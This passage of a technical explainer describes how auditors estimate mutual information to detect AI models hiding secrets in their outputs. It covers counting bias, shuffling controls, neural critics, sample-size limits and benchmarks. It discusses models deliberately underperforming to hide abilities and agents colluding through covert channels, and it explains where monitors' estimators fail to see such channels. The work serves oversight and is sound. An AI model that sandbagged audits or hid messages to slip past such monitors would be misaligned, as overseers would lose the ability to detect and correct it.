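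The explanation is often weak elicitation, meaning that the auditor did not find the prompt, training or task that would have brought out the ability. Better instructions alone raised Claude Haiku's count from 5 messages to 57. In the knapsack experiments, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B stayed at chance when rewarded only for a correct final answer. A sister model with about eleven times as many parameters got every answer right by step 30 and started using the hidden notes without being rewarded for it. Nobody could have predicted this from an audit of the smaller model. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, since they tested the leading models only with instructions and examples, the weakest of their three methods.

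The model may also be unwilling. Claude models often refused to take part in most of these experiments, so Schulz and colleagues left them out of all but the knapsack prompting test. An auditor can see an open refusal and record it as a missing result instead of a failure, but a model that deliberately does badly gets the same score as one that cannot do the task. Models that already hide information for their own purposes are the ones an auditor has most reason to worry about, and they would also have the most reason to fail deliberately. Training on worked examples makes deliberate failure harder, because the model no longer has to volunteer a method, but a model could in principle resist that too. An auditor who cannot count on the model's cooperation has to rely on the upper bounds or on tests that need no known message.

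## Estimating mutual information by counting, and its upward bias

A model can also reveal a secret through a habit that nobody asked for. An auditor who knows the secret behind each output can look for such a habit by counting. Suppose a customer-service model opens its answers with either "Hello" or "Hi", and the auditor suspects that the greeting depends on whether the model's context includes a note that the customer has complained before. The auditor sends the same request 100 times, adds the note to a random half, and counts the greetings.

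| | "Hello" | "Hi" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No note | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The plug-in estimate treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and computes the mutual information from them. If s is the value of the secret and f is the greeting, each cell of the table contributes

p(s,f) × log₂ [p(s,f) / (p(s) p(f))].

The fraction is the cell's frequency divided by the frequency expected if secret and greeting were unrelated, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each of the two cells with 30 outputs contributes 0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.25) = 0.079 bits, and each of the two with 20 contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.20/0.25) = −0.064 bits. The total is 0.029 bits per answer.

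This method needs no receiver, reference model or cooperation from the model being studied, but it usually gives a positive estimate even when the true mutual information is zero.

### Why unrelated variables give a positive estimate

Suppose the model ignores the note and picks each greeting half the time. The true mutual information is zero, and the expected count in each cell is 25, but the actual counts will rarely all be 25. Counts of 27 and 23 in the first row and 23 and 27 in the second give an estimate of 0.005 bits. Swapping the rows gives the same estimate, not −0.005 bits. Because the plug-in estimate is never negative, chance deviations in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

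The size of the error follows from writing mutual information as H(S) + H(F) − H(S,F), where F is the feature of the output, here the greeting. A plug-in entropy is too low on average, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves in a few lines, because a small sample looks more uneven than the distribution behind it. The shortfall grows with the number of possible outcomes. The joint entropy H(S,F) has the most outcomes, and since it enters with a minus sign, its shortfall raises the estimate. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three shortfalls. For a table with r rows, c columns and N samples, the result is

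bias ≈ (r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

The Miller-Madow correction, which dates from the 1950s, subtracts this amount from the estimate. In the greeting example, the correction is 0.007 bits, which lowers the estimate from 0.029 to 0.022 bits.

The bias can easily exceed the mutual information being estimated. Bâ simulated an insurance portfolio with three age groups and four claim levels, in which age provides only 0.014 bits of information about the claim level. With 100 customers, the bias is 0.043 bits, about three times the true value.

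The bias is much larger for larger tables. If the secret is one of 64 customer types, the feature is one of 64 opening phrases, and the two are unrelated, the formula gives a bias of 63 × 63 / (20,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.29 bits per answer with 10,000 samples. An auditor who multiplied that by a million answers a day would report a daily leak of about 290,000 bits, enough for some 9,000 32-bit keys, from a model that leaks nothing. Lowering the bias to 0.001 bits would take about 2.9 million samples, and a million answers would still appear to leak 1,000 bits.

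The Miller-Madow correction is only approximate here, because the table's 4,096 cells hold an average of only 2.4 samples each. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) derives a formula for such sparse tables. If all 64 types and all 64 phrases are equally common, the formula gives a bias of about 0.32 bits. The Miller-Madow correction would therefore leave about 0.03 bits of bias per answer, or some 35,000 bits a day.

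The plug-in estimate can be too low, as Paninski also points out. Suppose each customer type has its own opening phrase, so that the phrase reveals all 6 bits. Only 64 of the 4,096 cells can then contain samples, and the estimate is slightly too low, at 5.995 bits. Subtracting 0.29 bits would increase the error. A better version of the correction counts only the occupied cells, and here it adds the missing 0.005 bits.

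### When cells outnumber samples

The correction fails when the table has more cells than the auditor has samples. Suppose the auditor of the greeting model uses the full text of each answer as the feature, and all 100 texts are different. Each text then occurs with only one value of the secret, so the plug-in estimate is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no secret, whether or not the answers depend on the secret. The Miller-Madow formula for 2 rows and 100 columns subtracts only 0.71 bits, and the version that counts occupied cells subtracts nothing.

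*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) documents this failure on real tables, which cross-tabulate the class of each input with the region of a neural network's internal map that the input fell into. In the 56 tables with more than 0.3 occupied regions per sample, the plug-in estimate averaged 2.59 bits, and the Miller-Madow correction lowered this average to −1.15 bits, an impossible value. Three more elaborate corrections failed less visibly. In the 19 tables with more than 0.9 regions per sample, their results looked reasonable but, like the uncorrected estimate, stayed within 0.07 bits of the highest possible value.

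Small error bars do not mean that the bias is small. In the same tables, the spread between repeated training runs was 0.15 bits where samples were plentiful but only 0.03 bits where they were scarce, which is where the estimates were most wrong. Paninski found the same pattern in theory. If the number of cells grows in proportion to the number of samples, the variance of the standard estimators shrinks, but their bias never disappears, however much data there is. Confidence intervals based on that variance will then usually miss the true value. He therefore asks researchers to report the number of samples and the number of cells.

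Paninski proves that no estimator is unbiased for all distributions, because the average result of any estimator is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and entropy, which contains logarithms, is not. He also proves that no estimator is guaranteed to approach the true value if the number of samples grows more slowly than m^α, where m is the number of cells and α is some constant below 1.

Better estimators exist between these extremes. *Neural Joint Entropy Estimation* (2020) describes two approaches for variables with many possible values. One estimates the total probability of unseen values from the share of samples whose value occurred only once. If 30 of 100 samples have a value that occurs only once, the total for unseen values is probably about 30%. The other replaces the logarithm with a polynomial for rare values, where the plug-in method does worst. Paninski's estimator also uses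 polynomials and has a guaranteed limit on its error. In a test with 50 samples and 200 possible values, its largest error was about half that of the best standard method and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. But mutual information is calculated by adding and subtracting three entropies, so an auditor has to allow for the error in each.

### Shuffling the secrets

A simpler safeguard is to measure the false signal. The auditor keeps the outputs as they are, randomly reassigns the secrets among them, and recomputes the estimate. Shuffling preserves how often each secret and each feature occurs but breaks any link between them, so any information the estimate still shows is due to chance. After 1,000 shuffles, the auditor knows what range of estimates to expect when there is no channel.

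Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, used this control on a computer processor. One program encoded random numbers in how much of the processor's fast memory it used, and a second tried to detect them by timing its own memory accesses. The researchers collected a million samples for each measurement and compared the estimate with the upper end of the 95% range from 1,000 shuffles. The figures are in thousandths of a bit.

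| Processor | Estimate | Limit from shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1,667.3 | 0.5 |
| First fix | 10.4 | 6.0 |
| Final fix | 33.3 | 39.1 |

The final fix gave a higher estimate than the first, but only the first left evidence of a channel. Without the shuffled control, the final fix would have looked three times worse than the first. Wistoff and colleagues describe the final result as consistent with no channel, which does not rule one out, because a small enough channel would stay below the limit.

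For small tables with plenty of samples, the auditor can calculate the limit instead. Bâ uses a classical theorem that when the variables are unrelated, 2N times the plug-in estimate, in nats, follows a chi-square distribution. With a 2 by 2 table and 100 samples, the estimate for unrelated variables exceeds 0.028 bits only 5% of the time, so the greeting's 0.029 bits is just above the limit.

If the prompts vary, the auditor must shuffle secrets only among outputs to the same prompt, where secret and output should be unrelated. Suppose Spanish-speaking customers complain more often, and the model naturally greets them in Spanish. Shuffling across languages would also break this link between complaints and greetings, so the greeting would look like a leak even if the model ignored the note.

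Shuffling is better for deciding whether a channel exists than for correcting the estimate of its size. In the example where each of 64 customer types has its own phrase, shuffled data would average about 0.32 bits, but the estimate from the real data is not inflated. Shuffling also doesn't help when every text is different. With 100 such texts, the real data and every shuffle give 1 bit, so the auditor avoids a false alarm but would also miss a real leak.

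### Features measured on a scale

Some features are measurements, such as average sentence length or the delay before an answer. The auditor could sort them into bins and count, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. In one comparison in *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, corrected estimates with 8 bins per measurement had a correlation of 0.69 with another estimator's results across 15 networks. With 30 bins, the correlation was −0.89.

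Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger's *Estimating Mutual Information* avoids bins by using distances between samples. Suppose the secret is also a number, such as a confidential price. Each output is then a point on a chart, with the secret on one axis and the feature on the other. The method has four steps.

1. For each point, find its k-th nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps as the distance.
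2. Count the points whose secret lies within that distance, whatever their feature. Call this number a.
3. Count the points whose feature lies within that distance, whatever their secret. Call this number b.
4. Compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(a + 1) + ψ(b + 1) over all points.

ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the result is in nats. If the secret and the feature are closely related, outputs with similar secrets also have similar features. Each point's nearest neighbours are therefore very close, and few other points fall within the same distance on either axis. With 1,000 points and k = 3, counts of about 50 on each axis give an estimate near zero, while counts of 10 give 3.1 nats, or 4.5 bits.

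When the secret is a category, a variant finds the nearest neighbours among outputs with the same secret, then counts all outputs within the distance to those neighbours. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) deals with mixtures of discrete and continuous variables.

The great advantage of this method is that its estimates were zero, within statistical error, in every test that Kraskov and colleagues ran on unrelated variables, though they could not prove that this always holds. They recommend a k of 2 to 4 for measuring a relationship and a much larger k for testing whether one exists. They also warn that tied values give wrong results, and suggest adding a little random noise to break the ties. Features of text often have ties, since many answers contain the same number of words. For five networks in which 23% to 78% of the points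 coincided, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports that this method gave estimates at or near zero, while other methods gave 0.2 to 0.9 bits.

When the secret and the feature are strongly related, the estimate is too low, the opposite of the plug-in bias. The method assumes that points are spread evenly within the small box around each point and its neighbours, but if the secret almost determines the feature, the points lie along a thin line that crosses the box. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, prove that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information. With k = 1, the estimate for two measurements cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. A thousand samples can therefore give an estimate of at most about 10 bits, and an estimate of 32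 bits would need at least 4 billion. This limit hardly matters for a yes-or-no secret, where the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit. Gao and colleagues fit a tilted box to the points instead, which gave more accurate results for strong relationships in their tests with 5,000 samples.

### What a choice of features leaves out

Neither counting nor nearest-neighbour methods can handle a whole text. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit for such methods at about ten dimensions. Ten features with ten levels each have 10 billion possible combinations. The auditor must therefore reduce each text to a few features or use neural estimators, which can take whole texts as input.

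The true mutual information between secret and feature is a lower bound on the information the text carries about the secret, by the data-processing inequality, and this bound may be very loose. For example, a greeting and a closing phrase could work like the encrypted bit and its key, carrying 0 bits each but 1 bit together, so an auditor who tested every feature separately would find nothing.

The lower bound applies to the true value, which an estimate may exceed, and testing many features makes this more likely. Suppose an auditor tests the 100 answers for 200 unrelated yes-or-no features, none of which depends on the secret. About ten will pass the 5% test by chance, and the best will typically show about 0.06 bits, twice the figure for the greeting. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor would have to raise the limit from 0.028 to about 0.10 bits, and the greeting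 would no longer count as evidence.

The bias also favors features with many values. With 100 answers and a yes-or-no secret, the expected bias is 0.007 bits for a feature with two values but 0.35 bits for one with 50. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) corrects for this bias before comparing variables.

Paninski's lower bounds require the auditor to choose the features before seeing the data. To search for good features, the auditor can use half of the outputs for the search and measure the best feature on the other half. Alternatively, the auditor can repeat the entire search after each shuffle and check whether the best feature in the real data scores higher than the best features in the shuffled data.

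## Neural estimates and the limit set by sample size

Counting only works on a few features that the auditor chooses in advance, whereas a neural network can take in a whole text or image and search it for anything that depends on the secret. Both methods need a set of outputs with known secrets. For the neural estimate, the auditor matches each output with its own secret to make true pairs, then randomly reassigns the secrets to make shuffled pairs. The auditor trains a network, called the critic, to give true pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low scores. If the outputs do not depend on the secret, the two kinds of pair look alike and no critic can separate them. If the mutual information is high, a critic can separate them reliably, as *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) explains in applying the method to genes.

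To get from scores to bits, suppose the critic sees equal numbers of true and shuffled pairs. The odds that a given pair is true are then

r(s,y) = p(s,y) / (p(s) p(y)),

which is the same fraction as in the plug-in estimate. The mutual information is the average of log₂ r over true pairs. In the earlier example where a 3-bit secret picks one of eight openings, each matching pair makes up 1/8 of the true pairs but only 1/64 of the shuffled ones. Its odds are 8 to 1, and log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the prompts vary, the critic also needs to see the prompt, and the shuffling has to stay within each prompt, as with counting.

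### Three bounds

A trained critic is never perfect, so averaging its scores directly could overestimate or underestimate the mutual information. Most neural estimators instead use a formula whose value cannot exceed the true mutual information, however bad the critic is. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) derives the main ones from a common starting point. Below, T is the critic's score for a pair, E is an average over all pairs of one kind, and the results are in nats.

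The Donsker-Varadhan bound is

I(S;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[exp(T)].

High scores on true pairs raise the bound through the average, and high scores on shuffled pairs lower it through the logarithm. Adding 5 to every score adds 5 to both parts, so the bound stays the same. With the eight openings, a critic that scores matching pairs 2 and all others 0 gives a bound of 2.04 bits. Scoring matching pairs 5 gives 2.93 bits, and the bound approaches the true 3 bits as that score increases further. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a neural network to make this bound as large as possible.

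The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, is

I(S;Y) ≥ E_true[T] − E_shuffled[exp(T − 1)].

It has no logarithm, so a sample average estimates it without bias, but the overall level of the critic's scores must be right. The critic that scored matching pairs 5 and others 0 now gives −3.1 bits, which is useless as a bound. Lowering all its scores by 1.97 restores the 2.93 bits.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues also introduced in 2018, turns the task into a multiple-choice test. The critic sees a batch of K true pairs and has to say, for each output yᵢ, which of the K secrets belongs to it:

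I(S;Y) ≥ E[ ln ( exp(T(sᵢ,yᵢ)) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp(T(sⱼ,yᵢ)) ) ) ].

The numerator is the score of the right secret, and the denominator is the average score over all K secrets in the batch, including the right one. If the critic assigns the right secret probability p, the logarithm equals ln(Kp). If it assigns every secret the same probability, p is 1/K and the bound is zero.

All three formulas hold for a critic chosen without using the data it is evaluated on. During training, a critic can memorise which secret went with which text, leading to the same error as the plug-in estimate that gave 1 bit for 100 different texts. An auditor who wants a lower bound therefore has to compute it on outputs the critic was not trained on.

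### How the bounds fail

Since p cannot exceed 1, an InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for the common batch size of 64. An estimate of 32 bits, the size of the key in *TrojanStego*, would require a batch of more than 4 billion outputs. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, point out that the number of pairs to score grows with the square of the batch size, so this batch would require about 10¹⁹ scores.

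InfoNCE also falls short below this ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is I bits, even a perfect critic gives at most

I − log₂(1 + (2ᴵ − 1)/K) bits.

When the true value is 2 bits, the neural estimate is 1.19 bits with a batch of 4 and 1.93 bits with a batch of 64. When the output completely reveals a 6-bit secret, the estimate with a batch of 64 is 5.0 bits.

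MINE and NWJ have no such ceiling, but their estimates can be very unstable. If the output completely reveals a 10-bit key, only one shuffled pair in 1,024 matches by chance, and the penalty in both formulas depends almost entirely on these rare pairs. More than a third of the time, a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs contains no match. The critic then incurs no penalty for scoring matching pairs highly, and training can keep raising the estimate.

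Song and Ermon prove that with the best possible critic and n shuffled pairs, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, where I is the true value in nats. The same holds for MINE as n becomes large. With 1,000 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.12 bits if the true value is 3 bits, 1.5 bits if it is 10, and 47 bits if it is 20. A worse critic may give a steadier estimate but a looser lower bound on I.

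Poole and colleagues identify another problem with MINE. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so the estimated penalty is too small, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. Song and Ermon's own estimator, SMILE, limits how much any one pair can add to the penalty, which makes the estimate steadier, but it can still be too high.

### What a given number of samples can certify

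These failures belong to particular formulas, but McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no formula can avoid the underlying problem. Take any method that turns N samples into a number and that, whatever the true distribution, stays at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. If N is 50 or more, then for any distribution, with a probability of at least 96%, the number it returns is no higher than

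2 ln N + 5 nats.

| Samples | Most that any such method can certify |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 bits |
| 10,000 | 34 bits |
| 1 million | 47 bits |
| 1 billion | 67 bits |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 128 bits |

Using ten times as many samples raises the limit by only 6.6 bits. The theorem does not show that any method reaches these values, and neural estimators usually certify much less.

A sample gives almost no information about events too rare to appear in it. Suppose an auditor examines a million outputs, each containing a different 128-bit key, copied in full. Each output reveals 128 bits if the keys are random, but only 47 bits if they come from a fixed list of 148 trillion keys. A million draws from such a list would contain a repeated key only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor would almost certainly see no repeats in either case. A method that has to be right for every distribution must allow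 for the list, so it cannot certify more than 47 bits.

The proof constructs such a list for any distribution. It keeps the kN² most likely values, where k is a number chosen later, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the next kN² values. The altered distribution has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²), and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. Each of the rarer values has a probability of at most 1/(kN²), and N samples form about N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any rare value appears twice is at most about 1/(2k). If none does, the pattern of repeats in the sample looks the same under both distributions, and a method without assumptions can use only that pattern. With k = 74, the chance of a repeat is below 1% and ln(2kN²) is almost exactly 2 ln N + 5.

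For the Donsker-Varadhan bound, a similar argument gives a stricter limit. An event with probability 1/N will be missing from N samples at least a quarter of the time. The auditor therefore has to allow for the possibility that one shuffled pair in N has the highest possible score but does not appear in the sample. With that allowance, the bound cannot exceed ln N, which is about 20 bits for a million shuffled pairs. Belghazi and colleagues had claimed that MINE needs far fewer samples than this implies. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to a misapplied inequality and showed that the corrected analysis requires exponentially many samples.

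### Getting past the limit

The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. An auditor who chose the secrets knows more than that. If the auditor generated the keys at random, they cannot have come from a shorter list, and their entropy H(S) is known exactly. Poole and colleagues describe a bound for this case, which Barber and Agakov published in 2003:

I(S;Y) ≥ H(S) − E_true[log₂ 1/q(S|Y)].

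The decoder q is a model that reads the output and assigns a probability to every possible secret. Any decoder gives a valid lower bound on what the channel carries, and a better decoder gives a higher one. Suppose the auditor plants random 128-bit keys in 10,000 outputs, and the true key has an average surprisal of 10 bits under the decoder. The lower bound is then about 118 bits. If the auditor mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the decoder, no key's surprisal can exceed 134.6 bits, and a Hoeffding interval lowers the certified figure to about 116 bits. If the auditor did not know how the keys were chosen, 10,000 outputs could certify at most 34 bits. The 124-bit certificate from 100 planted messages relies on the same knowledge. A decoder that gives probabilities has the advantage of also counting partly recovered keys.

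The auditor may instead know the model's own probabilities. If the secret is in the model's context, the auditor can read off p(Y|S), the probability of each output given its secret. With any reference model q that has no access to the secret, Poole and colleagues give the upper bound

I(S;Y) ≤ E_true[log₂ 1/q(Y)] − E_true[log₂ 1/p(Y|S)].

This bound is the one from the reference model minus the variation unrelated to the secret. With a reference that treats the eight openings as equally likely, it gives the exact value in all three cases of the earlier table, including zero when chance picks the opening. A harmless model with varied outputs therefore no longer looks suspicious. The bound requires the sampler to follow the model's probabilities, and it does not cover a secret in the weights.

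An auditor who can score every output under K different secrets does not need a reference model. A lower bound is the average logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under its own secret and its average probability under all K. Leaving the output's own secret out of the average probability gives an upper bound. With 64 secrets, this takes 4,096 scores. The lower bound cannot exceed log₂ K, or 6 bits here, so the method suits small secrets such as a customer type.

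The remaining option is to give up the guarantee and estimate mutual information as a difference of entropies, as McAllester and Stratos propose. For an audit, this means training one model to predict outputs without the secret and another to predict them with it, then subtracting the second model's average surprisal from the first's. The sampling error of these averages shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, even when the entropies are large. But each average overestimates the entropy by that model's prediction error. The difference is therefore too high if the model without the secret has the larger error, and too low if the model with the secret does, for example because it failed to learn how the secret affects the text.

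McAllester and Stratos compared the estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional variables with a known relationship. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples, with settings tuned to bring it as close as possible to the right answer. Converted to bits, the results were:

| Estimator | True value 6.0 | True value 26.6 | True value 153.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 3.9 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
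| NWJ | 2.9 | 13.3 | 72.8 |
| MINE | 3.7 | 13.5 | 49.9 |
| Difference of entropies | 6.0 | 26.5 | 150.3 |

The values for NWJ and MINE overstate how well they usually did, because both were highly unstable and these are their best runs. The difference of entropies benefited from a simple relationship that its models could learn easily. On real text, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave about −2.5 bits. Nobody knows the true values for the real pairs. McAllester and Stratos note that a guaranteed lower bound on the entropy of text would amount to proof that no vastly better predictor can exist.

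### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Ryu and colleagues fixed InfoNCE by changing its multiple-choice test. In the original, multiplying the odds of all K secrets by the same factor does not change the critic's answers, so the critic never learns the true odds. The corrected version, InfoNCE-anchor, sometimes presents a batch without the right partner and allows the answer "none of these". A critic whose odds are all too high will give this answer too rarely, and training corrects it. The auditor can then average the logarithm of the odds over true pairs, as in the definition of mutual information. The resulting estimate can exceed 6 bits with a batch of 64, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In tests with that batch size and true values of 2 to 10 bits, InfoNCE-anchor came closest to the truth on artificial data, images of digits and numerical representations of film reviews.

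The method in *Neural Mutual Information Estimation with Vector Copulas* (Chen, Ou and colleagues, 2025) first learns how each variable is distributed on its own and converts both to a standard form. It then fits a simple model, the vector copula, to the relationship between them, and makes that model more complex only if this improves predictions on held-out data. On 10,000 pairs of small images with a true mutual information of 7, it estimated 6.53, compared with 5.46 for MINE and 3.83 for InfoNCE. On another set of images with the same true value, it did slightly worse than MINE, estimating 5.02 against 5.39. On text, its estimate of 2.01 was the closest for Llama-3 representations of film reviews, where the true value was about 2.1. With representations from BERT, an older model, and a true value of about 1.5, it estimated 1.22 and MINE estimated 1.42.

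Chen and colleagues first compressed each image and text item to 16 numbers. This could be a serious problem when looking for a hidden channel, because compression that keeps the main content may discard the details that carry the message. For example, it might discard CycleGAN's faint patterns, and a representation of a text's meaning may lose information hidden in its wording.

Abdelaleem and colleagues studied when estimates from high-dimensional data can be trusted. They found that this depends on how many underlying dimensions the relationship involves, not on how many numbers describe each item. In one test, two 500-dimensional variables shared 4 bits of information through only 10 underlying dimensions, and their method recovered that value almost exactly from 256 samples. When they spread the same 4 bits over 100 underlying dimensions, the method recovered only part of the information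 even with about 100,000 samples, and it did worse with 500. Their analysis suggests that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions. A leak through one habit, such as a change of tone, should therefore be much easier to measure than one that slightly changes hundreds of unrelated word choices.

Abdelaleem and colleagues also give a way to detect a failed estimate. The auditor repeats the estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data and plots the results against the number of parts. If the results lie on a straight line, extending it gives the value for unlimited data. If they curve, the auditor should report that the estimate failed. With 16,384 pairs of noisy digit images, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, where the true value was about 3.3. It cannot remove the ceiling set by batch size. With batches of 128, InfoNCE levelled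 off near 7 bits when the true value was 8. SMILE greatly overestimated the same 8 bits as the sample grew, until Abdelaleem and colleagues modified its critic to prevent overfitting.

No estimator is best in every setting. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared three families. Estimators based on a critic, such as MINE and InfoNCE, stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but could not measure high values. Estimators that model the data's distribution could measure high values, but they needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few. In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods from the previous section outperformed the critic-based ones with a fraction of the computation.

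For text, a language model can serve as the critic without any training. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) ask a model to divide probability among a few candidate labels for a text and an "other" option. The method needs no access to the model's internal probabilities. They tested it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on word associations, emotions in online comments and logical relations between sentences. The best prompting methods ranked pairs by how informative they were, and these rankings had a correlation of up to 0.78 with rankings from human data. Such a ranking is useful for finding suspicious outputs, but it does not give a number of bits.

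The main difficulty on two of the three datasets was knowing how common each label was. For word associations, supplying the true frequencies raised the correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. An auditor who assigned the secrets already knows how common each one is. The auditor could also prompt the language model for the probability of each possible secret given the text, and use these probabilities as the decoder q in the bound for known secrets. The bound would be valid even if the probabilities were badly calibrated, as long as they sum to 1.

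### Why a low estimate is weak evidence

A critic can measure only the dependence it has learned to see. If a sender encrypts its messages with a fixed key, the text still carries them in full, but a critic would have to break the cipher from examples to detect them. Its estimate would stay near zero however many outputs the auditor collected. Less elaborate channels can also escape a critic that is too small, has too little data or sees only a compressed version of the text. *An estimate of 0.1 bits from one of these lower bounds is compatible with a channel of any size up to the entropy of the output.*

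A clearly positive value on fresh outputs is much more informative, although its size may be wrong. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) uses a neural estimator to look for secret cooperation in the records of AI agents. It sets its alarm threshold by running the same estimator on control episodes, so it can detect a channel even when it cannot reliably measure the channel's capacity. It also discards any configuration whose estimate is still changing as the sample grows.

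## Testing an estimator where the answer is known

A neural estimate may be too high, too low or stuck at a ceiling, and the number alone does not show which. An auditor can find out by running the same estimator on data that share a known number of bits. These data have to resemble the audited outputs, because an estimator can be accurate on one kind of data and fail on another.

The most common test uses Gaussian data, which consists of pairs of numbers where each number follows a bell curve and the two have a chosen correlation ρ. Their mutual information is exactly −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.87 gives about 1 bit. But correlation is the only connection between the two variables in such data. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested a method that measures only correlations. It was accurate on Gaussian data but failed when they cubed one of the variables, although cubing is reversible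 and leaves the mutual information unchanged. Song and Ermon ran the same two tests on neural estimators, and the one that did best on the Gaussian data did poorly on the cubed data. *Beyond Normal* (2023), which tests estimators on a wider range of distributions, concludes that Gaussian tests give overly optimistic results. A text might reveal a secret through its first word or through a slight preference among synonyms, and accuracy on Gaussian data is weak evidence that an estimator would detect either.

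### Pairs that share a label

*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) builds test data from real images and texts. In the simplest case, Lee and Rhee flip a fair coin to choose the digit 0 or 1, then sample two different handwritten images of that digit. The images have only the digit in common, and a simple program can tell a 0 from a 1 without error, so they share exactly 1 bit. Four such pairs, tiled into two larger images, share 4 bits. To get fractions of a bit, Lee and Rhee sometimes switch the digit of the second image, which has the same effect as the careless copyist's errors. Switching it 11% of the time leaves 0.5 bits.

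The text version uses film reviews with one of two labels, but the estimators never see the words. They receive numerical representations from BERT, which Lee and Rhee had fine-tuned to make the labels easy to read. (This is also the suite on which Ryu and colleagues tested InfoNCE-anchor.)

Lee and Rhee varied the critic's design and size, the estimator, the number of independent labels, the size of the data, the strength of an irrelevant background, and the network layer that supplied the data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square, in bits) when the true value was 10 bits.

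| Estimator | Gaussian data | Images | Text representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| NWJ | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| MINE | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| SMILE, strictest setting | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

NWJ was among the three worst of the seven estimators and settings compared on Gaussian data, but it was the best on images. InfoNCE was off by about 4 bits everywhere because Lee and Rhee kept the batch size at 64, which limits its estimate to 6 bits. Their results therefore don't show how much a larger batch would help.

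The critic's design mattered more than its size. A joint critic, which processes both items together, was reliable on all three kinds of data. A bilinear critic, which only multiplies features of one item by features of the other, was inaccurate on images and text. Increasing the joint critic from one layer to as many as five made no consistent difference.

Enlarging the images from 100 to 10,000 pixels hardly changed the estimates either. When the true value was 1 bit, most estimators gave 0.98 to 1.00 at every size, while the strictest SMILE setting gave 0.75. An auditor who knows about a consistent error like this can correct for it.

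Estimates became unreliable with more than about 4 independent labels for Gaussian data, 36 for images and 64 for text representations.

Lee and Rhee's test with added backgrounds is the most relevant to hidden channels. They placed the digits on top of unrelated photographs, which leaves the true value unchanged. When that value was 2 bits, all the estimators became much less accurate once the background's strength passed 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an audit, the ordinary content of the text is the background, and it is usually far stronger than the signal.

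Foresti and colleagues, in their comparison of estimator families, object that pairing images by label only tests whether an estimator can solve a classification task. They also paired images by brightness, which varies continuously. On raw images of digits that shared 7.2 bits through brightness, MINE was off by 3.3 bits and NWJ by 5.0. But MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE were off by at most 0.04 bits on colour photographs that were paired by label and first reduced by a trained network to 16 numbers each. Good results on such representations are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work in an audit. Lee and Rhee could fine-tune BERT to bring out the shared label because they knew what it was, whereas an auditor doesn't know which feature of the text carries the secret.

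### Checks that need no true value

Even when nobody knows the true value, estimates should obey the rules of mutual information. Song and Ermon propose three tests:

- If two variables are independent, the estimate should be zero.
- Processing either variable should never raise the estimate.
- Two independent copies of a pair should give twice the estimate for one.

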